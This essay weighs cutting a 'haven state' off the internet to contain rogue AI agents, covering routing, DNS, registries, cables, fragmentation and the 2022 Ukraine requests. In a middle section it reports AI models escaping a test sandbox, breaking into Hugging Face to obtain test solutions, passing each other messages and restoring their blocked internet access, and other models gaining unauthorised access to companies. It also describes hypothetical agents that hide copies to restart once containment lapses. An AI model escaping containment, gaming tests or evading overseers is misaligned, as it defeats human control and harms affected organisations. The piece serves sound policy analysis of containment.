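# Cutting a country off the internet to contain rogue AI, and the risk of fragmenting the internet

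## How countries connect to the internet and how outsiders can cut them off

Rogue agents are AI systems that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. A haven state is a country where many of them are running on servers and whose government will not remove them, or has tried and failed. Suppose that new copies keep appearing abroad, and that the copies seem to coordinate over the internet. Other governments could offer the haven state help, apply pressure or use force against the data centres. They could also try to contain the agents by severing the country's links to the global internet. This is called outside disconnection because actors outside the country make the decision.

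The scenario is hypothetical, but proposals for AI emergencies already include parts of it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the measures for a catastrophic loss of control into three classes of severity. Segmenting or shutting down networks falls in the middle one. The highest includes "cross-border infrastructure decoupling", though Gruetzemacher intends that for accidents, such as many systems interacting faster than people can follow, and not for an AI system that works against its overseers. On geopolitics, Gruetzemacher says only that dealing with entrenched systems will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND think tank, covers the engineering in far more detail, but asks whether the United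 States could shut down the internet everywhere, not in one country. Gruetzemacher and Vermeer both treat cutting links as containment, which may stop agents from spreading or coordinating but still leaves somebody to remove them before the links are restored.

Internet engineers and the institutions around them have done the detailed thinking about cutting off a single country, much of it in the weeks in 2022 after Ukraine asked for Russia's removal from shared internet systems. They were writing about war and sanctions, but their account of how the systems work also applies to a haven state for rogue AI. Their judgement of what is proportionate may not apply, because sanctions aim to change a government's mind, while containment aims to stop traffic.

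### Routes, names, addresses and certificates

No country can be cut off from the internet at a single point. The internet consists of autonomous systems, networks that each have one operator and one routing policy. The operator may be an internet provider, a university, a company or a ministry. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 of these networks in January 2026. About 11,400 carried traffic for other networks, and the rest carried only their own.

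Autonomous systems find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the new route with those it already holds and, if the new one is better, stores it and announces it onward with itself as the next step. A network can also withdraw a route it has announced. A neighbour that receives the withdrawal first searches its stored announcements for another path to the same addresses. If it finds one, it switches to that path and announces the change. It passes the withdrawal on only if no path is left. A country therefore disappears from the internet only when the last route into it is gone. Until then, networks normally switch to the routes that remain.

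Networks connect to each other in two main ways, transit and peering. In transit, a network pays another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Private companies sell this service, including the American carriers Cogent and Lumen. In peering, two networks exchange their own users' traffic directly, often for free. Much peering happens at exchange points, where many networks meet. Some exchange points are membership bodies, such as LINX in London, and others belong to companies. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) reports that a network connected to ten exchange points can reach 56% of all autonomous systems.

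Countries vary widely in how many such links they have. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) describes a range from countries where a single transit provider, perhaps a legal monopoly, connects every domestic network to the outside world, to countries where many providers each deliver traffic to a small share of the addresses. A haven state's place in that range would heavily affect how hard it is to isolate.

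Routes alone are enough to move data, but people also rely on shared systems for names, addresses and trust:

- **Names.** The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as a website's into a numerical address. At its top is the DNS root, which holds the entries for endings such as .com and for country domains such as .ru. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in the United States, coordinates the root's contents. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers that publish them, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, Vermeer notes, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.
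- **Addresses.** Five regional registries hand out blocks of numerical addresses and record who holds them. RIPE NCC, based in Amsterdam, serves Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, under policies that its community of network operators sets. The registries also support signed records that state which network may announce which addresses.
- **Certificates.** A certificate authority issues the digital certificates that let a browser verify a website and encrypt the connection. Many hundreds of authorities exist. Most readers will know their work only as the padlock in the address bar.

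ICANN and the registries use multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments run shared functions together, and governments don't make all the decisions.

### What outsiders could cut

Foreign carriers could stop providing transit to the country. Each withdrawal removes a path, and the remaining paths may be slower, more expensive or congested. Cogent announced in March 2022 that it would stop serving Russian customers. *How Refusing Russian Networks Will Impact the Internet* (Campbell and Gahnberg, 2022) described the result as one less path for international traffic, though a potentially significant one, since Cogent's customers included some of Russia's largest networks. The monitoring company ThousandEyes found that Rostelecom, the state-owned carrier, was still exchanging routes with foreign transit providers, including Cogent, on 8 March. This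 shows how slowly an announced exit takes effect at least as much as it shows resilience. A complete cut would need every foreign network that connects directly to the country to refuse its routes. A single network that kept its links open could carry the traffic the others refused, up to the capacity of those links.

Cutting off a haven state might also cut off a neighbour that shelters no rogue agents, because some countries reach the internet through networks in another. Kentik, a network-analysis company, pointed out that two of the Russian carriers Cogent dropped also supplied transit to Central Asia and Mongolia, and that disconnecting Rostelecom would affect Iran, Azerbaijan and Belarus. According to *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (2019), Iraqi Kurdistan depended on Iranian networks for internet access between 2010 and 2012, and Afghanistan was in a similar position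 until early 2018.

Exchange points could close the ports of the country's networks. The networks would then lose direct routes and have to send traffic over longer paths, but it would still arrive. Internet Society's *Two Months of War* (2022) observed this rerouting among Russian providers, with longer delays and higher transit costs. LINX suspended only two Russian networks, Rostelecom and Megafon, and Trusin and colleagues saw no fall in the number of Russian routes there. Although these are Russia's largest providers, they apparently had little or no traffic at LINX, so the case is a poor test of the effects of a coordinated closure by several big exchanges.

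If a country's domain were removed from the DNS root, names with that ending would stop working, both inside and outside the country, as stored copies of the old entry expired. Routes and numerical addresses would keep working, as would any service with a second name under .com. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues, 2022), a statement by engineers, internet officials and European legislators, concluded that the effects would fall almost entirely on civilians, since military networks are unlikely to depend on foreign name servers. Vermeer's doubt about attacks on the DNS also applies here, because a capable AI agent could use stored records or connect by numerical address. Disabling the root servers inside the country would achieve even less. *Impact of Ukraine’s Requests to Block Russia’s Access to the Internet* (Campbell and Gahnberg,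 2022) explains that these servers hold local copies of a public file, so queries would travel a little further to reach another copy.

The registries could withdraw address records, but the addresses would remain in the networks' equipment, and the networks could go on announcing them. If the registry later gave the same block to somebody else, two networks would claim it, and traffic could end up at either. Registries could do more through the signed records, though losing one does not by itself take a network offline. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) found that about 59% of routes (610,651 of 1,030,983) had a valid signed record on 31 January 2026. Nearly all the others had none and were still in the routing table. Altering a record to contradict a network's announcements would have more effect, because operators that check the records would automatically reject the routes. Groothuis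 and colleagues thought this could be quick, precise, reversible and reasonably effective, but they called it an unacceptable risk. Operators who saw a security system turned into a sanction might abandon it, which would make everyone's routing less safe.

Certificate authorities could revoke the country's certificates, as the Japanese authority GlobalSign did for thousands of Russian domains in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. Browsers then block the affected sites or show a warning. Data can still flow, and users can click past many warnings, which teaches them to ignore warnings. A site can also get a new certificate from another authority, including one its own government controls. Revoking certificates seems close to useless for containment, because agents that communicate with their own copies don't need a certificate that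 a browser accepts.

Cutting cables is the only measure here that attacks the physical connection. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic, by the estimate Vermeer cites, and disabling the right ones could remove most of a region's capacity or isolate it altogether. An island with two cables is easier to isolate than a country with land borders on all sides. Satellite service, overland fibre and large companies' private links would survive. Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and thinks it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet in time to matter, but this does not establish how hard it would be to isolate a particular country.

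These measures would not necessarily stop traffic inside the haven state, so agents there could keep running and coordinating with each other over domestic networks.

The bodies that could act on a whole country through one office, chiefly ICANN, control functions that people need but software can often do without. But the links that carry the data belong to many carriers, exchanges and cable owners under different governments. The Internet Society's *The Impact of Efforts to Disconnect Russia from the Internet* (2022) makes a similar distinction for a different purpose, separating political requests to governing bodies from the withdrawals by Cogent, Lumen and LINX. The Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, regarded those withdrawals as unintended consequences of sanctions.

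### Fragmentation, shutdowns and the precedent

People who oppose disconnection usually object to more than the outage. They fear fragmentation, the division of the internet into parts that no longer connect fully or share the same names, addresses and rules. The popular word is "splinternet". Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a white paper for the World Economic Forum, distinguish three kinds:

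| Kind | Working definition, in brief | An example they list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Conditions in the infrastructure that keep systems from exchanging data fully, or the internet from working consistently everywhere | A significant alternate DNS root |
| Governmental | Government policies and actions that constrain or prevent uses of the internet to create, distribute or access information | Centralising and terminating international connections |
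| Commercial | Business practices with the same effect | Blocking content by the user's location |

Disconnection by outsiders would span these categories, because governments would probably press for it, companies would carry out much of it, and the break would appear in the infrastructure. It also doesn't fit neatly into the paper's distinction between benign self-separation, such as installing a firewall, and separation that one party forces on another. Governments that refuse a haven state's traffic may see isolating it as a firewall, but for the people who live there it is plainly forced.

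Drake and colleagues add that fragmentation varies in depth and duration, and that the sustained kind, with self-reinforcing consequences, deserves the most concern. By that standard, a two-week cut-off that left no lasting changes to the internet would be a fairly minor case, however much it harmed people. It would matter much more if it led a dozen governments to spend the following decade preparing to live without the shared internet.

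A government shutdown is a government's deliberate interruption of internet access in its own territory. Its effect on users is much the same as that of a cut-off by outsiders, but the authority and the practical means differ. A government can give orders to the carriers under its jurisdiction, while outsiders have to persuade or coerce firms in several countries. Vermeer's analysis of BGP notes that control over American backbone carriers might let Washington isolate the United States, but shutting down routing worldwide would require control over many foreign carriers as well. The distinction is less clear if a haven state's government wants the agents gone, cannot remove them, and cuts its own links at its neighbours' request. That would still be a government shutdown, and it would set a different precedent from a cut-off imposed against the government's will.

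Critics expect that precedent to do harm in three ways. The first is more government shutdowns, because rulers who want to silence their own population could cite other states' decision that a whole country's connection was expendable. The Internet Society's *People in War or Crisis Need the Internet More Than Ever* warns that disconnecting countries legitimises a "dangerous playbook" for regimes that want to control access in later conflicts.

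Another is more sovereign routing, meaning national control over the paths traffic takes and the ability to keep a domestic network running alone. A government that had seen a neighbour cut off would have a reason to build this even if it had no quarrel with anyone. Groothuis and colleagues predicted that a country whose domain was removed would probably set up an alternate root immediately, and that others would follow. A network that must run alone needs both a separate root and control over its routes.

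The last fear is that rival governing bodies will emerge. ICANN and the registries depend on networks everywhere being willing to treat their records as authoritative, partly because they are neutral. Campbell and Gahnberg note that some governments were already calling for multilateral control, which would let states make such decisions. If the existing bodies helped isolate a country, those governments would have a stronger case for replacing them or founding competitors. Unlike the other fears, this one depends on how the country is cut off. Carriers could withdraw transit without any decision by ICANN or a registry, which would leave both formally neutral but still give every government watching a reason to want its own routes.

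## The case for keeping disconnection available against rogue AI

Whether those harms are worth risking depends on what disconnection could achieve in an emergency that milder measures could not. No published author appears to have proposed isolating a particular country to contain rogue AI, but most parts of the argument appear in writing about AI emergencies. The argument is that cutting links would slow rogue agents, that a single country where they remain safe can undo their removal everywhere else, and that governments cannot improvise such a measure once a crisis has started. It does not require anyone to want a cut-off or to expect one to defeat the agents by itself.

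Agents have to move very large files to copy themselves to a new machine, but short messages may be enough for them to coordinate. A cut that left a country with a few slow links would therefore hamper copying more than coordination. The number of copies outside the haven state falls if other governments can find and remove them faster than the state exports new ones, and grows otherwise. An incomplete cut could still be worth having if it slowed exports enough for removals to outpace them.

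If agents keep running in the haven state, their removal elsewhere may not last. If thirty governments clear their data centres and one does not, the remaining agents can keep looking for ways back in, and the thirty have to repeat the work. The British government made a similar argument in September 2026, when it rejected an emergency power to switch off AI systems. It said that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. The same argument could equally support a power that reaches abroad.

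Preparation is the least controversial part of the case. Carriers under several governments would have to act at nearly the same time, and someone would have to decide beforehand who gives the order, which services stay connected and what ends the cut. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security team. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the means to do it.

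### Gruetzemacher's framework

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a framework for deciding when such measures are warranted. It covers only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or "extremely costly". If regaining control is impossible, no response will help, and the only remedy is to make infrastructure harder to seize beforehand. Gruetzemacher calls the extremely costly cases adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental otherwise, for example if people have become too dependent on AI to switch it off.

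Disconnecting the systems involved tends to stop an accident, but an adversary adapts. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidents, meaning automatic measures that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like a halt in share trading or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If the breaker is compromised, the system should default to disconnection. Against an adversary, officials would escalate in steps, each requiring higher authority, and would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

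Both approaches use the three classes of severity. Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, and Class 2 shuts it down so widely that the loss of medicine, food and water could affect billions of people.

| Class | Escalation against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints |
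| 1 | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic collateral damage | Shutdowns across several jurisdictions, cross-border infrastructure decoupling |

Network cuts appear on both sides of Class 1. Cross-border decoupling fits awkwardly in Class 2, because Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for that class, where a false alarm could be disastrous. Gruetzemacher also expects governments to decouple under "pre-negotiated protocols", so a country that had signed one would be taking part in its own isolation. For a haven state with adversarial agents, the relevant measure would be network segmentation in Class 1.

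How much a cut helps also depends on when it is made. Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has just escaped is vulnerable for a short time, before it has backup infrastructure, and a cut would probably do the most good then. A swarm of weaker agents is hard to eradicate because it is spread across cloud servers and consumer devices. By the time outsiders have identified a haven state, pressed its government to act and seen it refuse or fail, they are more likely to face the swarm.

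Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves out the geopolitical implications and lists the lack of discussion of international coordination among the paper's most significant limitations. A government that wants to disconnect another country faces a choice between coordination and violating that country's sovereignty. The paper mentions this choice in passing, but Gruetzemacher does not say when a government would be justified in acting without consent.

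### The July 2026 escape and the AI Kill Switch Act

From July 2026, governments had a real incident to discuss. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities in an environment it had designed to isolate them from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The model mainly responsible was a research system the company had never intended to release.

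OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives some support to the case for network cuts. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately, but they left messages for each other in shared internal software and passed on ways to reach the internet. Early in July the security team closed one route and rebuilt the software, which wiped the messages. By 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access, so clearing one system while the agents' source kept running had gained very little time.

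The incident also shows how late an emergency measure might come. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who led the response in early July did not know how much it mattered. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants shutdown to become automatic eventually.

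The incident is much weaker evidence about haven states. The agents were working in OpenAI's own evaluations, which the company could stop itself. No foreign government obstructed the company, and nobody had to disconnect a public network, let alone a country.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By then Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems from running, cut off users and shut the systems down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department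 of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, and companies that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The bill does not cover foreign networks. It contains no power over carriers, exchange points, cables or domain names, and its one provision on other countries allows investigations there "consistent with applicable law". The definition of a covered company does not mention nationality, so a foreign developer with enough revenue might meet it. Even then, the department would be ordering the developer to stop its own system. A developer has no obvious way to stop copies running on somebody else's servers, and those copies are what would make a country a haven state.

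The bill might not have covered the July incident either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The July breach began in a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

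British proposals have similar limits. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. It would also have required operators to prepare by installing the necessary equipment and holding regular emergency exercises, but it contained nothing about foreign networks. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October, after rejecting a kill switch, the government proposed powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Those powers would cover foreign companies, but not the networks that connect a country.

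### What other emergency plans include

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists measures for an emergency shutdown. Investigators would find the hardware running a rogue system, for example by tracing its internet address. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms would check their customers' identities, so that AI agents could not easily rent computers or earn money. Turning off a system that has stayed in data centres is relatively straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anything would work. They suggest research into cyber weapons, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics, and shutting down parts of the power grid. Surprisingly, this drastic list omits cutting a country off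 the internet, though that may only be because they were thinking about machines rather than borders.

The players in the RAND exercises wanted to lock down networks, but with China's help. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, and they thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while working closely with it against a rogue AI. The scenario had agents all over the world, so there was no single haven state to isolate. The players' preference for cooperation is still relevant, because a haven state's own engineers and police may be best able to find the agents, and disconnecting the country over its government's objections could end their help.

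Controls built into AI chips might allow action inside a haven state without cutting its people off the internet. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only while they had a valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of these controls exist, but they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and governments would have to coordinate to put them in every advanced chip. The controls would also have to be in place before the emergency, and they would not affect older chips made without them.

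The closest thing to a proposal for isolating one country concerns cyberattacks by states. A blog post from the security company Zscaler describes a "big red button" that would isolate the American internet in a catastrophe. The writer suggests that governments with enough diplomatic support could also use it to punish a "Rogue State", but concedes that the idea may be politically untenable or technically impossible. Punishment is also a poor model for containing rogue AI, since the government of the country where the AI agents are running may be trying to get rid of them.

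### From cutting a network to cutting a country

Plans for AI emergencies mostly target machines and the networks that connect them. The weakest step in the argument for keeping disconnection available is extending these plans to a whole country.

The best reason to disconnect a whole country is that outsiders lack authority over the networks inside it. They could begin by refusing traffic only from networks where they had found rogue agents. If the government were able and willing to help, its engineers could follow the agents to the next network and remove them. In a haven state, where the government can't or won't help, the agents could keep moving between domestic networks, and outsiders would have to block one after another. Eventually the border might be the only place outsiders could contain the agents, because they control the links on their own side of it.

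Cutting off a haven state works only if the agents are concentrated there. If many copies already run undetected in countries whose governments believe they have none, isolating one country achieves little. Outsiders may not know which is the case. OpenAI took weeks to understand what agents were doing on its own systems, and foreign governments would be trying to count agents in a country they could not inspect.

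Gruetzemacher also warns that Class 1 measures assume the AI system depends on infrastructure that "authorities can access and control". That is almost by definition untrue of a haven state, because outsiders control only their own ends of its links. *The Resilience of the Internet to Colluding Country Induced Connectivity Disruptions* (Mell, Harang and Gueye, 2017) examined how far a group of countries could isolate others by acting together. It found that connections between countries were getting stronger over time, which suggests that isolating a country was becoming harder. A coalition may at best be able to slow traffic to and from a well-connected haven state.

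Ending the cut could be harder than starting it. Gruetzemacher would keep containment in place until the threat was gone, because lifting it earlier would bring back the original danger. In one of the paper's examples, a system hides copies of itself on consumer devices, with a program that watches the news and restarts it when containment relaxes. Inspectors would need access to machines all over a haven state to rule that out, and its government would already have refused or failed to remove the agents. The cut would also make remote inspection harder. An emergency measure could then last for years and become the sustained kind of fragmentation that Drake and colleagues considered most serious.

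Under Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion, officials should not act until the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage from containment. This rule does not settle whether other countries would be justified in disconnecting a haven state, because it does not distinguish between the people who are harmed and the people who benefit, and it makes no explicit allowance for the precedent. Much of the benefit would go to people abroad, while residents of the haven state would bear most of the immediate harm and have no vote on the decision. Gruetzemacher also wants governments to secure food and medical supplies in advance, so that leaders are willing to act. In the case of a haven state, the people who most needed those supplies would live outside the planners' jurisdiction.

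A protocol governments signed in advance would ease several of these problems. A signatory could decide which services kept a connection, agree to admit inspectors and help set the conditions for reconnecting. This would suit a government that had tried and failed to remove the agents, but one that wanted to shelter them would have little reason to sign.

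## The case for never disconnecting a country

Four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked the bodies that coordinate the internet's names and addresses to act against Russia, and they refused. Their reasons, and those of the engineers and civil society groups who supported them, make up most of the case against ever disconnecting a country from outside, whatever its government has done. Anyone who plans to isolate a haven state would have to answer that case.

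### Ukraine's request and the replies

In a letter on 28 February, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister for digital transformation, asked ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, to revoke the country domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic equivalent) and .su (a leftover from the Soviet Union), permanently or temporarily. He also asked ICANN to help revoke the certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia, listing one in St Petersburg and three in Moscow. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Request from Ukrainian Government* (2022), a separate letter to RIPE NCC, contained the same requests and another to withdraw the right of all Russian members to use their internet addresses.

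Fedorov complained that Russian websites were spreading propaganda and that online attacks from the Russian side had made it harder for Ukraine's citizens and government to communicate. He justified the measures as sanctions that would counter propaganda and help end the aggression, but he did not say that they would stop the attacks.

Marby refused on 2 March, writing that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", in a letter quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. For country domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country concerned. Marby expected "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system if ICANN began to act on one country's requests about another. He added that independent operators run the root servers and other organisations issue the certificates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request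 to cut Russia off*. In response to Fedorov's point about propaganda, he argued that people get reliable information only if they have broad access to the internet.

RIPE NCC's board had already resolved on 28 February that war and political disputes should not affect "the means to communicate". Kaufmann (2022) announced the resolution to members the next day in *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*. The board had used nearly the same words in a 2014 resolution. In the formal reply to Ukraine on 10 March, managing director Hans Petter Holen wrote that RIPE NCC had no mandate to withdraw the addresses and could not act alone under Dutch law and the policies its community sets (RIPE NCC, 2022). He thought that withdrawing them would probably have little immediate effect on Russian traffic but could harm coordination everywhere. He also assured Ukrainian networks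 that they would not lose their addresses if the war kept them from paying their bills.

Many people in the field welcomed the refusals, but not everyone did. CircleID's *ICANN, RIPE and ISP War Crime Complicity Exposure* (2022) argued that the organizations were private corporations, free to grant the requests and answerable for refusing them. ten Oever (2022), in *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*, a message to the RIPE mailing list, agreed that war should not affect the means to communicate, but pointed out that it already did. Ukrainians later had a more specific complaint. According to UATV English, Russian companies took over the IP addresses of Ukrainian providers in occupied areas and re-registered them through RIPE NCC. If that is right, a registry that treats both sides alike can still register addresses that one side took from the other.

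### The argument from trust

Marby and Holen both appealed to trust, but neither stated the whole argument. It can be pieced together from their letters and later statements by people who agree with them.

The case for never disconnecting a country begins with the fact that networks use the shared systems voluntarily. In a lawsuit over Iran's country domain, the US government told the court that nothing in the technology prevents somebody outside the United States from publishing a different root and persuading operators to treat it as authoritative (reproduced in CircleID, 2016). The address registries are in much the same position, because operators look up who holds which addresses and then decide for themselves where to send traffic.

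Operators rely on these records because they expect them to be accurate and even-handed. Ibrahim, RIPE NCC's chief community officer, makes this the main argument for neutrality in *Internet Coordination in Times of War*, writing that the registry is valuable because networks trust its entries and expect it to maintain them by agreed processes. On this account, a registry must be neutral to do its job, even if its staff have strong views about a war.

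If ICANN or a registry made one exception, every other government would learn that its own entries are safe only while it stays in favour. Restoring the entries later would not undo that lesson, which is why Campbell and Gahnberg warn that a reversible measure may have irreversible effects. Some governments would prepare to leave by setting up the alternate roots that Groothuis and colleagues predicted or a separate register of addresses, perhaps only as a backup at first. Ibrahim expects lost trust to encourage such alternatives until different parts of the internet rely on different records. Campbell and Gahnberg note that no protocol exists for handling the address conflicts that would follow.

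The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is weaker than it looks, because governments already know that the power exists. DNSRF, a research group on the domain name system, defends the refusals in *Reflecting on the Internet community's response to the Ukraine invasion*, but concedes that a single board of directors has the authority to split the root. Governments would learn from a cut-off that the board was willing to use that authority, but a cautious government might have begun to prepare without knowing this.

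The last step of this argument is a prediction. None of these writers gives an example of a country that left the shared systems because it had seen another removed, and ICANN refused in 2022, so nobody could observe what would have followed. A government could also distrust ICANN a good deal and still stay, because if it set up its own root, it could no longer be sure that a name leads to the same place at home and abroad. That would be a nuisance for its businesses and for anyone trying to reach them.

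The argument also applies much better to some ways of cutting off a country than to others, because it concerns functions that everyone shares and that have no ready substitute. Carriers, by contrast, sell a service under contract, their customers know that it may stop, and they usually have competitors. A government that had watched Cogent and Lumen withdraw from Russia might buy transit from carriers in several countries, which would add links to the internet rather than divide it. If every carrier refused a country at once, it would not have that option, and the lesson for other governments would be closer to the one that opponents of disconnection fear. But ICANN and RIPE NCC did not argue this in their 2022 letters. They explained why they themselves should not act, and said much less about whether anyone else may.

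### The harm to civilians

Another argument against disconnecting a country is that it would hurt the wrong people, and this would hold even if no other government reacted. On 10 March 2022 Access Now (2022) and more than 40 other organisations wrote to President Biden about growing calls to restrict Russians' access to the internet. The signatories included Human Rights Watch, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Russian digital rights group RosKomSvoboda and US Ukrainian Activists. They condemned the invasion and supported strong, targeted measures against the Russian government, but objected that a cut-off would hurt Russians who were organising against the war, reporting on it or trying to find out what was happening in Ukraine.

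They also thought it would help the Russian government. The Kremlin had been building tools for a "sovereign internet" to control what people inside Russia could see. If foreign services disappeared, users would have to move to Russian ones, which the authorities could censor and watch. Some would turn to pirated software, which is easier to hack.

The signatories wanted the US Treasury to issue a general licence, a standing permission under sanctions law, for the services and equipment people need to communicate online. The United States had made similar allowances in its sanctions on Iran, Cuba and Syria. The signatories did not ask for a ban on all restrictions, but they said any that remained should meet the human rights tests of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, and that governments should review them regularly and state what would end them. This standard is demanding,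 but it might permit disconnecting a country if the danger were grave enough and nothing milder would work.

The Internet Society, which signed the letter, goes further in its own statements. Andrew Sullivan, its chief executive at the time, wrote that unplugging another country is as wrong as a government unplugging its own, as quoted by Domain Incite. The Society says that sanctions should never disrupt access to the internet, and that it cannot support decisions which damage the network "even when there are valid reasons for sanctions". It wants sanctions to exempt internet infrastructure where needed. The G7 countries have partly agreed. The Internet Society reports that, after the refusals, they committed to exempting telecommunications services from their sanctions on Russia.

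Only the Internet Society comes close to saying that no reason would justify anyone disconnecting a country, and even its statements are about sanctions and war. ICANN and RIPE NCC described the limits of their own roles, and the civil society groups set conditions.

### Yugoslavia in 1999 and Iran's domain in 2016

Supporters of a permanent rule can also point to past restraint, much of it American. In spring 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, President Clinton signed an order banning American companies from supplying services there. Loral Orion, an American satellite company, supplied bandwidth to two of the country's main internet providers. Yugoslavia had only four links to the outside world, according to Wired News' *US May Pull Belgrade Bandwidth* (1999). Loral Orion warned its customers that it might have to stop service, and asked the Treasury whether the order applied.

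On 14 May the State Department denied that the United States was trying to cut off information to Serbia. Its spokesman, James Rubin, said that open access could "only help the Serbian people know the ugly truth" about atrocities in Kosovo. *Belgrade Satellite Link Safe* (Kahney, 1999) reported this as a decision to keep the link, though Loral was still waiting for the Treasury to confirm it. The Christian Science Monitor's *After more sanctions, Serbs fear they'll be forced offline* reported that five days later a Belgrade internet provider said Loral had told it there was no final decision. At that stage, the State Department had only made a public statement about a rule that the Treasury enforced.

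People in Belgrade disagreed about how much a cut would have mattered. Kahney thought the overloaded network would probably have collapsed. A webmaster at an internet café told the Monitor that it would survive but become much slower, because some providers also had land lines. The Yugoslav government owned all of those lines, while private firms ran many of the satellite services, so a cut would have sent customers to the state. The civil society groups predicted the same effect for Russia 23 years later.

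As Rubin explained, the United States kept the link because it believed that access served its own war aims. This limits the case as a precedent, because a government with that reason has not promised to keep a country connected if the connection becomes dangerous. Alex Krstanovic, a founder of one of the affected providers, saw this problem immediately. He asked whether Washington, if it was deciding which information was good, would cut the link or bomb his offices when it decided that the information was bad.

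In the second case, American victims of terrorist attacks and their families had won judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars against Iran, Syria and North Korea but could not collect. In June 2014 they served legal orders on ICANN to try to seize the three countries' domains, .ir, .sy and .kp, and the addresses that supported them. A district court threw the orders out that November. According to Domain Incite's *Judge blocks seizure of Iran’s ccTLD*, the court held that country domains were not property that creditors could seize under local law, because a domain does not exist apart from the services of the people who run it.

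In August 2016, the appeals court upheld the result in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* on different grounds (Henderson, 2016). The plaintiffs lost most of their arguments because they had not raised them properly. Their remaining argument relied on a rule that lets victims of terrorism seize a state's assets. The court declined to allow the seizure because it could not be carried out without harming third parties, whose interests were "enormous" (Justia's summary of the ruling, *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2016).

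The trust argument played a part in the decision. The US government had supported ICANN in a brief, quoted by Domain Mondo, that described internet governance as "trust-based". The judges discussed the danger that a forced transfer would lead other operators to abandon ICANN's root for a rival one, which some writers call a "doomsday scenario". They said they did not need to decide whether that description was accurate, because ICANN was not liable for the attacks and its interests deserved protection either way. *Weinstein* is therefore good evidence that American judges took the risk of a split root seriously, but they did not find that a split would happen.

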